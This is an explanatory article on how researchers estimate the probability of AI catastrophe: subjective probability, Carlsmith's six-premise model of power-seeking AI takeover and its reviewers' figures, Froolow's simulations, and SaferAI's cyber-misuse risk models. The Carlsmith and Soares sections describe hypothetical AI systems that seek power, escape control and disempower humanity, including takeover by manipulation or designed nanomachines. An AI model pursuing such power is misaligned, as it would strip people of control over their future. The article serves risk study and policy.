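# Combining formal models and intuitive expert judgment in estimates of AI catastrophe risk

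## What are model-derived and intuitive estimates of AI catastrophe risk?

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause harm of a stated size by a stated date. Researchers produce these estimates mainly to set priorities and inform policy, and they commonly use one of two methods. For a model-derived estimate, an analyst breaks the catastrophe into steps or causes, assigns a probability to each and calculates the total. An intuitive estimate is an expert's overall judgment of how likely the whole event is, made by weighing everything at once. The two often differ, even when the same person makes both. A combined estimate merges them by a stated rule.

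In an invented example of a model-derived estimate, an analyst gives a 60% chance that by 2050 AI systems will be able to cause a disaster that kills a million people. The analyst gives a 20% chance that such a system escapes human control if it has that ability, and a 10% chance that people fail to stop it in time if it escapes. The product is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 1.2%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of AI takeover has this form, with more steps.

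*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an example of intuitive estimates, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In answer to one question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Each gave a single number and did not have to show how they reached it. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

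### Probability for an event that has not happened

Most work on extinction risk uses the subjective, or Bayesian, account of probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. The frequentist account bases probabilities on how often something has occurred over many repetitions, so it may not give any probability for an event that has no precedent and cannot be repeated.

Philosophers have tried to make degrees of belief measurable by tying them to bets. On the betting analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the ticket pays a pound and the person would trade it at five pence, their degree of belief is 5%. The event does not have to be repeatable. The analysis is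 awkward for the end of the world, because a winner could not collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed such a bet, which would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

Degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. Suppose someone gives a 3% probability to a catastrophe from deliberate misuse of AI, 4% to one from an accident, and 5% to one or the other, when the two cannot both happen. Using tickets that pay 100 units if the event occurs, an opponent can sell that person the two separate tickets for 3 and 4 units, buy a ticket that covers both events from them for 5, and keep 2 units whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call beliefs coherent if they don't allow one. The same requirement applies to an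 expert who estimates the probability of both the steps of a catastrophe and the catastrophe as a whole. If the steps cover every way it could happen, but the total they imply differs from the expert's overall estimate, the expert's beliefs are incoherent somewhere.

Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person can assign an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.01% or 99% and be perfectly coherent either way. A stronger test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who answers ten factual questions and says "80% sure" each time should get about eight right if they are well calibrated. If they get five, they are probably overconfident. But a perfectly calibrated person would still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time, so a serious test needs many more questions. A person who says "50%" to every true-or-false question will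 also be well calibrated, but their answers show no knowledge of the subject.

A single event cannot test whether an expert is well calibrated. If an expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and no catastrophe occurs, that outcome fits an estimate of 0.1% or 30% nearly as well. Evidence that the expert's estimate is trustworthy has to come from their forecasts on other questions.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

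Definitions of "AI catastrophe" differ by many orders of magnitude in the harm they require. California's 2025 law on large AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of catastrophic harm. Other studies concern the death of a tenth of humanity, or extinction.

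The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much estimates depend on the threshold for catastrophe, the date and the assumed pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026, one panel of experts gave forecasts for two thresholds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median by 2050 was 5% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 1% if it progresses slowly. The median for that same catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030 with slow progress and 10% by 2100 with rapid progress. Because the same panel gave both figures, this 125-fold difference comes from the date and the assumed pace of progress.

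Nor do the definitions nest neatly, with extinction as the far end of one scale of damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe, C, from an existential loss, E, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Civilisation might recover from a catastrophe. And people might lose meaningful control of their future for good through gradual institutional change, with no catastrophe along the way. The probability of existential loss therefore has two parts:

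P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and that the chance of permanent loss is 10% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The total chance of permanent loss is then 2% (0.2 × 0.1) plus 4% (0.8 × 0.05), or 6%. An analyst who modelled only the catastrophe would report 2% and miss the two thirds of the risk that comes from futures without one.

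Smaller changes in wording also affect estimates. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, another group of respondents estimated the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the question about AI advances causing either outcome in any way, even though the event they were asked about seems narrower. No respondent saw both wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians are hard to reconcile.

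Public figures' estimates of "doom" are even harder to compare because some people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. But definitions do not explain all of the spread. Even on the survey question with the 5% median, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

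### Where judgment enters

Decomposition means splitting an event into steps or causes and estimating each one separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts could not observe how often reactors fail catastrophically, so they estimated how often parts fail and operators err, then combined those estimates using two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forwards depending on whether each safety system works.

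For AI, the model's result relies heavily on expert opinion, as the expert's direct figure does. According to Jackson and colleagues, the inputs to an AI risk model come from experiments such as capability tests, historical records such as incident reports, and expert judgment. Tests can indicate that an AI system has a dangerous ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports are incomplete and often don't make clear how much AI contributed. Experts fill these gaps, ideally through expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from them.

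Judgments about a model's inputs can affect its result more than anything else in the model. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which two groups estimated the risk of a global pandemic from laboratory research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. Both groups used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

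Both kinds of estimate depend on judgment. A modeller uses it to choose the steps, set each number and decide what to assume about how the steps depend on one another, whereas an expert giving an intuitive estimate makes a single judgment about the whole event. A reader who rejects one input of a model can replace it and recompute the result, but a reader who doubts an expert's bare "10%" can only accept it, discount it or ask for reasons. However, the expert can take account of factors the model leaves out. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an expert may privately break the event into parts before naming a figure. If the expert does not state the parts, the figure still counts as intuitive, since nobody else can check the calculation.

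### Inside and outside views, randomness and ignorance

Forecasters also distinguish between an inside view, in which they reason from the details of a case about how it would unfold, and an outside view, in which they start from how often similar things have happened. Estimates of the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes rely on the outside view. Researchers count past events and use the average gap between them to derive an annual probability.

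The historical record can mislead even for hazards like asteroids. If asteroids of a certain size strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year, a century of observation has about a 67% chance of containing no strike, and a naive analyst might conclude that the risk is zero. Counting near misses helps. Events that would have killed everyone pose a further problem, because no observer could have one in their past, however likely it was. There is no past AI catastrophe to count, so anyone taking the outside view has to choose a comparison, such as earlier technologies or earlier predictions of doom, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

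This distinction differs from the one between model-derived and intuitive estimates. A modeller can use past accident rates in a multi-step model, and an expert can base an intuitive estimate on little more than a sense of how such predictions usually turn out.

Estimates also mix randomness (aleatory uncertainty) with lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin in the air and for one that has already landed under someone's hand, but only the second has an answer that a person could find by looking. Much of the uncertainty about AI seems to be epistemic. Whether a given training method produces systems with dangerous aims is presumably a fact about the method that researchers do not yet know. Jackson and colleagues describe the uncertainty as deep because experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them.

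A 10% estimate can therefore reflect quite different beliefs. An expert might think that many AI projects each pose a small, separate risk. Or the expert might give a 10% chance to a theory that implies disaster is nearly certain. In that case, good evidence about the theory should move the estimate close to 0% or 100%.

Multiplying the probabilities of two steps can give the wrong answer when the steps are related. If each step gets 50% only because both depend on the same unknown fact, the chance of both is 50%, not the 25% that multiplying gives. A modeller can avoid this error by asking for the probability of the second step assuming the first has happened. This quickly becomes laborious, because five parameters make ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters make forty-five. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that the assumption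 is rarely justified.

### How Beard, Rowe and Fox judged the methods

The 2020 survey by Beard and colleagues is still the broadest comparison of methods for producing these estimates. It collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods behind them, along with some promising but untried ones, into four families. Analytical approaches use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our position in the sequence of all humans. Modelling approaches use data or explicit structure. Subjective approaches use one expert's opinion or the average of many, while structured approaches use opinions that have been weighted, refined through discussion or traded in a market.

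They then informally rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour in using the available evidence, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Family | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Analytical | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Modelling | Low | Low | High | Low |
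| Fault trees | Modelling | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Modelling | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Modelling | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Subjective | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Subjective | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Structured | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
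| Enhanced solicitation | Structured | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Structured | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is similar to a fault tree but more flexible, and the modeller states how each factor's probability depends on the others. Enhanced solicitation covers training experts, questioning them more skilfully and having them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Weighted aggregation includes Cooke's method, which scores experts on questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues thought this method was poorly suited to unprecedented events.

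No method came out best. The three strongest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation) were all hard to carry out, and the easy methods were mostly poor. In a later exchange with the risk analyst Seth Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but maintained that the field could easily do better on both. The ratings are the authors' own judgments and nobody has checked them against outcomes, so they are better read as informed opinion than as a measurement of the methods' accuracy.

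The survey found that every source discussing AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and that the main method was a simple average of survey answers. Even when each expert's answers are coherent, averaging can produce two different group estimates, depending on whether it is done before or after multiplying the probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chance that superintelligent AI arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it causes extinction if it does at 1%, 50% and 90%, respectively. The medians are both 50%, which multiply to 25%. But the experts' own totals are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

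Beard and colleagues called for structured elicitation in place of these surveys, and named two procedures. In the Delphi technique, experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons before they revise. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), unlike Delphi, does not seek consensus. Experts argue with one another directly, then submit final estimates in private.

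Saeri and colleagues have since run a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if no new safeguards are added, with catastrophe set at the level of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A better survey procedure can clear up misunderstandings and reveal experts' reasons, but calibrating their estimates requires a track record, which the procedure can't provide.

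Beard and colleagues also considered whether to merge the results of different methods. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had evaluated such methods in 2013, proposed giving all the results to a panel of experts, who would each reflect on them and then state a probability for the whole event. Beard and colleagues objected that this would homogenise quite different perspectives, lose insight and perhaps add bias, and they preferred to let the methods develop separately. Their objection is reasonable, but somebody who must act on a single number will merge the estimates anyway, and unless they state their rule for merging, nobody else can see how they did it.

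## How does a formal model produce a probability of AI takeover?

The best-known model-derived estimate of the probability of AI takeover uses six premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070 without anyone having intended it. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that every premise holds.

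The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic planning), and they model the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over humans (strategic awareness).

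| Premise | Content | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
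| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a short argument for each probability. He left a 20% chance that the incentives premise is false, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the tasks that seem to require a planning agent. The alignment difficulty premise concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet, and he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot in those, though he thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. His 40% for disempowerment reflects how much further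 a failure would have to go to leave humanity without any power than to cause a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas.

Carlsmith was not confident in the result. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also regarded the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

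In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give revised probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot see which ones he changed his mind about. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase, because setting that premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 7.9%. He must have raised another premise or put more weight on scenarios that the six premises don't cover. Without the new inputs, the revised figure is closer to an intuitive estimate than to a model-derived one.

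### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of these reviews, some of which he added later. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. All figures in the table are percentages.

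| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
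| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | none | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
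| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The reviewers gave their own overall figures, which need not equal the product of their answers. For instance, Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%.

The highest overall figure is nearly four million times the lowest. The median of the twelve overall figures is 2.75%, but multiplying the median answers to each premise gives 8.9%. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which rebuilt Carlsmith's model as interactive software in 2023, gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%, probably because it also multiplied medians. A reviewer who gave the median answer to every premise would therefore reach about 9%, but most of the actual reviewers' overall figures were lower.

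The premises show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree in a way that their totals of 1% and 5% cannot. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty gives 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they thought it more likely than he did that people will build such systems and find them hard to align. On the remaining three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Nearly all of their optimism is therefore about what happens after deployment.

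### Objections to the six steps

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute declined to use the six premises and worked from a three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. The first premise covers timelines, the second covers the difficulty of alignment without first assuming strong incentives, and the third combines all the later steps into disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gave these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again come to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which come to about 77%, and thought even this was too low. He objected in part that long chains of premises tend to lower the total probability, a worry known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

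But Carlsmith's own total hardly changed when he went from six premises to three, so the number of steps cannot explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of the gap comes from the merged premise, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's. They disagree there about what AI will be able to do and how suddenly, and rearranging the premises would not settle that. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to defeat humanity by thought alone, for example by designing microscopic machines and hiring people online to make the parts. He also expects such abilities to arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% right doesn't do 90% of the job. Carlsmith answered that technologies usually start out poor and improve, as aeroplanes did after the first flights of a few hundred feet in 1903.

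Other objections concern what the premises mean. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model pointed out that even if alignment is hard and some developers are reckless, others might still build well-behaved systems. A single probability for high-impact failures is therefore an intuitive judgment that averages over very different scenarios. In some, aligned systems help with defence. In others, earlier accidents have already prompted a strong response, or a dangerous system appears too quickly for any response. The premise's trillion-dollar damage threshold also fits badly with a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure, which might do little visible damage until it was complete.

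Forecasts of other milestones also cannot easily replace the timelines premise. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but when asked separately about artificial general intelligence by the same year, they gave 40%.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad returns to the premises on which his estimate was lowest. He examines the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would mostly have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of its leading defences establishes one. This argument concerns the inputs to a model like Carlsmith's and doesn't dispute how the model combines them. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1%,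 with everything else unchanged, cuts the result from 5% to about 0.013%. However, a thesis that nobody has shown to be true may still have a fair chance of being true, so justifying a number as low as 0.1% takes positive evidence against the thesis.

### From single numbers to distributions

Multiplying six single numbers doesn't show how uncertain those numbers are. The MTAIR modellers tried to show this uncertainty by replacing each number with a probability distribution based on the reviewers' disagreement.

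They worked in log-odds. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 95% has log-odds of about 2.9 and 5% of about −2.9. Log-odds can take any value, so an analyst can model them with a bell curve and convert back to probabilities that always fall between 0% and 100%. A probability whose log-odds follow a bell curve has a logit-normal distribution.

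For each premise, the modellers made the curve as wide as the reviewers' answers were spread out in log-odds. They centred it on a chosen median, which could be the reviewers', Carlsmith's or the user's own. The software then drew one random value for each premise, multiplied the six and repeated the process many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. With the reviewers' medians and spread, half of the resulting totals were below 1%, and about a tenth were above 15%. (The project's software can also mix in more general "outside view" arguments.)

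This distribution shows how the probability of catastrophe, a single number for each expert, would differ across imaginary experts whose answers vary as the reviewers' did. An individual can use the same method to express doubt about their own inputs. The spread then shows how far new information might change their estimate, not how often catastrophe occurs.

### Froolow's argument that low-risk worlds are more likely

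In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), a health economist writing under the name Froolow surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The six questions adapted Carlsmith's premises, but took the invention of advanced AI as given, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone causes deliberately. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

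Froolow then simulated 5,000 totals. For each one, the simulation drew one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiplied the six answers. More than half of the totals were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across all the totals. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that people concerned about AI had overestimated it because they reason poorly about chains of uncertain probabilities.

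Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and no later draw can raise it, since even a draw of 100% leaves it unchanged. When answers vary widely, a chain of six draws will often include at least one very low number, so most of the products are small and a few are large.

Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, though, arises because Froolow also averaged the survey answers using their odds, which gives near-certain answers such as 99% a large influence on the average. The ordinary mean of the simulated totals was about 9.6%. The dispute is about the remaining gap, between 9.6% and 1.6%, and which of those figures should be called "the risk".

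### Mean or median?

Take an invented catastrophe that needs two steps. An analyst thinks each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with an even chance of each, and that finding out about one would reveal nothing about the other. There are four equally likely cases:

| Probability of step one | Probability of step two | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
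| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median is 9% and the mean is 25%. If the analyst had been sure that each step had a probability of exactly 50%, both would have been 25%. Uncertainty about the inputs lowers the median by almost two thirds but doesn't change the mean.

This is a general result. If X and Y are independent uncertain quantities, the mean of their product equals the product of their means:

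E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y)

Widening the distributions without moving their means therefore cannot change the mean of the product. The median has no such protection.

The mean is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for protection. Imagine 400 situations like the analyst's, 100 of each kind. On average, catastrophe happens in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them, or a quarter. An insurer who charged 9 units for a policy that pays 100 if catastrophe happens would collect 3,600 units and pay out 10,000. On the betting account of probability, the analyst's degree of belief is 25%, whatever mix of possibilities produces that average.

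The MTAIR modellers made the same reply to Froolow, using Carlsmith's numbers. As they widened the distributions around Carlsmith's six premises, the median overall probability fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because they held each premise's median fixed, and widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six numbers are above 50%, so the net effect was downward. When they held the premises' means fixed instead, the mean overall probability did not change.

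Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when we would expect many. The method suits this question because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that the number of civilisations is below one, which depends on the whole shape of the distribution. Suppose a coin toss settled whether the galaxy contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The mean would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone, so seeing no others would be unsurprising. In the AI case, the quantity being estimated is already a probability, so anyone who wants one overall probability has to take the mean of its distribution.

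Froolow thought the shape of the distribution mattered more than any single summary, including the 1.6%. The essay is persuasive on this point, because the shape determines how much it is worth to learn more before acting. In the two-step example, suppose that catastrophe would cost 100 units and that a precaution costing 20 would prevent it entirely. Doing nothing costs 25 on average, so buying the precaution is better. But if research could first reveal which of the four cases is true, the precaution would be worth buying only in the 81% case, and the average cost would drop to 9.75. Research that cost less than about 10 units would therefore be worth doing. If the analyst were certain that each step had a 50% probability, there would be no such uncertainty for research to resolve.

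Froolow therefore urged funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and thought it would be especially informative to learn whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The self-described experts also differed most from the whole sample on this step. On average, they put the probability that such an AI would disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

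### When survival needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires all of its premises to hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts it with Soares's view that any one of several conditions could cause catastrophe, so survival requires avoiding all of them.

Uncertainty then has the opposite effect on the median. Suppose humanity survives only if two safeguards both hold, and each safeguard is equally likely to be 10% or 90% reliable. The probability of survival is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the probability of catastrophe is 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%. The mean is 75%, the same as if each safeguard were fixed at 50%, but the median rises to 91%. Froolow's reasoning would lead us to conclude that we probably live in a high-risk world, even though the uncertainty about each part is the same. This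 method doesn't measure danger, because it makes the world look safer or more dangerous depending on which outcome the modeller writes as a list of requirements.

To reverse this effect, a modeller has to claim that safety has several separate requirements, not just reword the premises. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, with a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, a 20% chance that the incentives won't be strong, and so on, and arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This is still the same model, because any one of the six reassuring outcomes is enough for safety.

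Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that asking how a catastrophe might unfold leads people to picture one AI system and forget how many developers there will be. If any of those developers could cause the disaster, he argued, humanity has to reach a state in which none of them will, and a very high probability of failure may be reasonable. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in many other hazards, including human misuse of well-behaved AI.

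The Cold War also gives a reason not to treat survival as a list of requirements. The rival powers got through it without meeting any tidy set of conditions for safety, and a model that requires such a set excludes that kind of outcome. The MTAIR modellers thought analysts should be unsure which structure to use, and suggested building both kinds of model and comparing them. That seems right, since the choice changes which events count as a catastrophe and can alter the mean as well as the median. Estimating the inputs more carefully will not correct a wrong choice of structure.

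### What correlation does

The rule that the mean of a product equals the product of the means holds only if the uncertain inputs are uncorrelated. In general,

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if high values of X tend to go with high values of Y. Return to the two-step catastrophe, and suppose that one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes both steps 10% likely or both 90% likely. The probability of catastrophe is now either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. If the steps moved in opposite directions, so that one was always 10% likely when the other was 90% likely, the mean would be 9%.

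An analyst can get the 41% from single numbers by estimating the chance of step two given that step one has happened. The overall chance of step one is 50%. If it happens, the probability of being in the dangerous case rises from 50% to 90%. The chance of step two is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the chance of both steps is half of 82%, or 41%. Carlsmith's format calls for this kind of reasoning, but he warned that people may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

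A simulation that draws each input separately loses the connection between an expert's answers. A reader of Froolow's essay illustrated the problem with two experts, one who gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another who gives each 99%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks between the two experts separately at every step, most of its totals mix their answers, and the mean falls to about 2.6%. But the experts probably disagree because they have different overall views of how AI will turn out, in which case an expert who is wrong about one step is likely to be wrong about the others too.

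MTAIR's model also treated the inputs as independent. Froolow acknowledged that correlation was the most serious weakness of the method, and checked its effect by keeping each respondent's six answers together. The geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, which Froolow considered too small a change to matter when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. But the ordinary mean, which is the figure needed for making decisions, rose from 9.6% to 17.3%.

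## How do experts supply the numbers inside a model of AI misuse risk?

The people who put numbers on Carlsmith's premises had little to go on except argument. Models of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, can draw on more evidence, because criminals were attacking computer networks long before they had AI. The most detailed method for building such models comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyber-attacks.

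AI companies usually add safeguards if a system's score on a test of dangerous abilities passes a threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a score is an input to a risk model, not its output. In SaferAI's method, experts judge how a given score would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they do.

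### The arithmetic

For each kind of attack, the model calculates the expected loss per year by multiplying four parameters: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To get the probability of success, it multiplies the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, given that the attacker has completed the step before.

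In the invented example below, AI raises the chance of success at each of three steps by a quarter and changes nothing else.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of passing step one | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Chance of passing step two | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of passing step three | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.06 | 0.117 |
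| Successful attacks per year | 12 | 23.4 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $24 million | $47 million |

The loss nearly doubles, because 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. If AI also raised the other three parameters by a quarter, the loss would reach about $92 million, although no single change looks dramatic.

The same structure can give the probability of a rare disaster. If each of the 200 yearly attempts independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 0.2%.

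### Building the model

SaferAI's analysts begin by choosing scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model. The analysts kept attacks that have been common historically, that the attacker could realistically carry out, and that AI seemed likely to help with. After several rounds of advice from four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. This selection favours familiar attacks, so it could miss a new kind that only AI makes possible.

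They then split each scenario into parameters. For the steps of an attack they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, and they kept only steps whose failure would stop the attack. Splitting more finely makes each question easier to answer but leaves out more of the ways an attack can unfold. If an attacker can try two routes through a step, the model uses the chance that at least one works. For independent routes with 30% and 20% chances of success, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

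The analysts next estimate a baseline for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They use past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and an expert reviews each model. Good data are scarce because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet.

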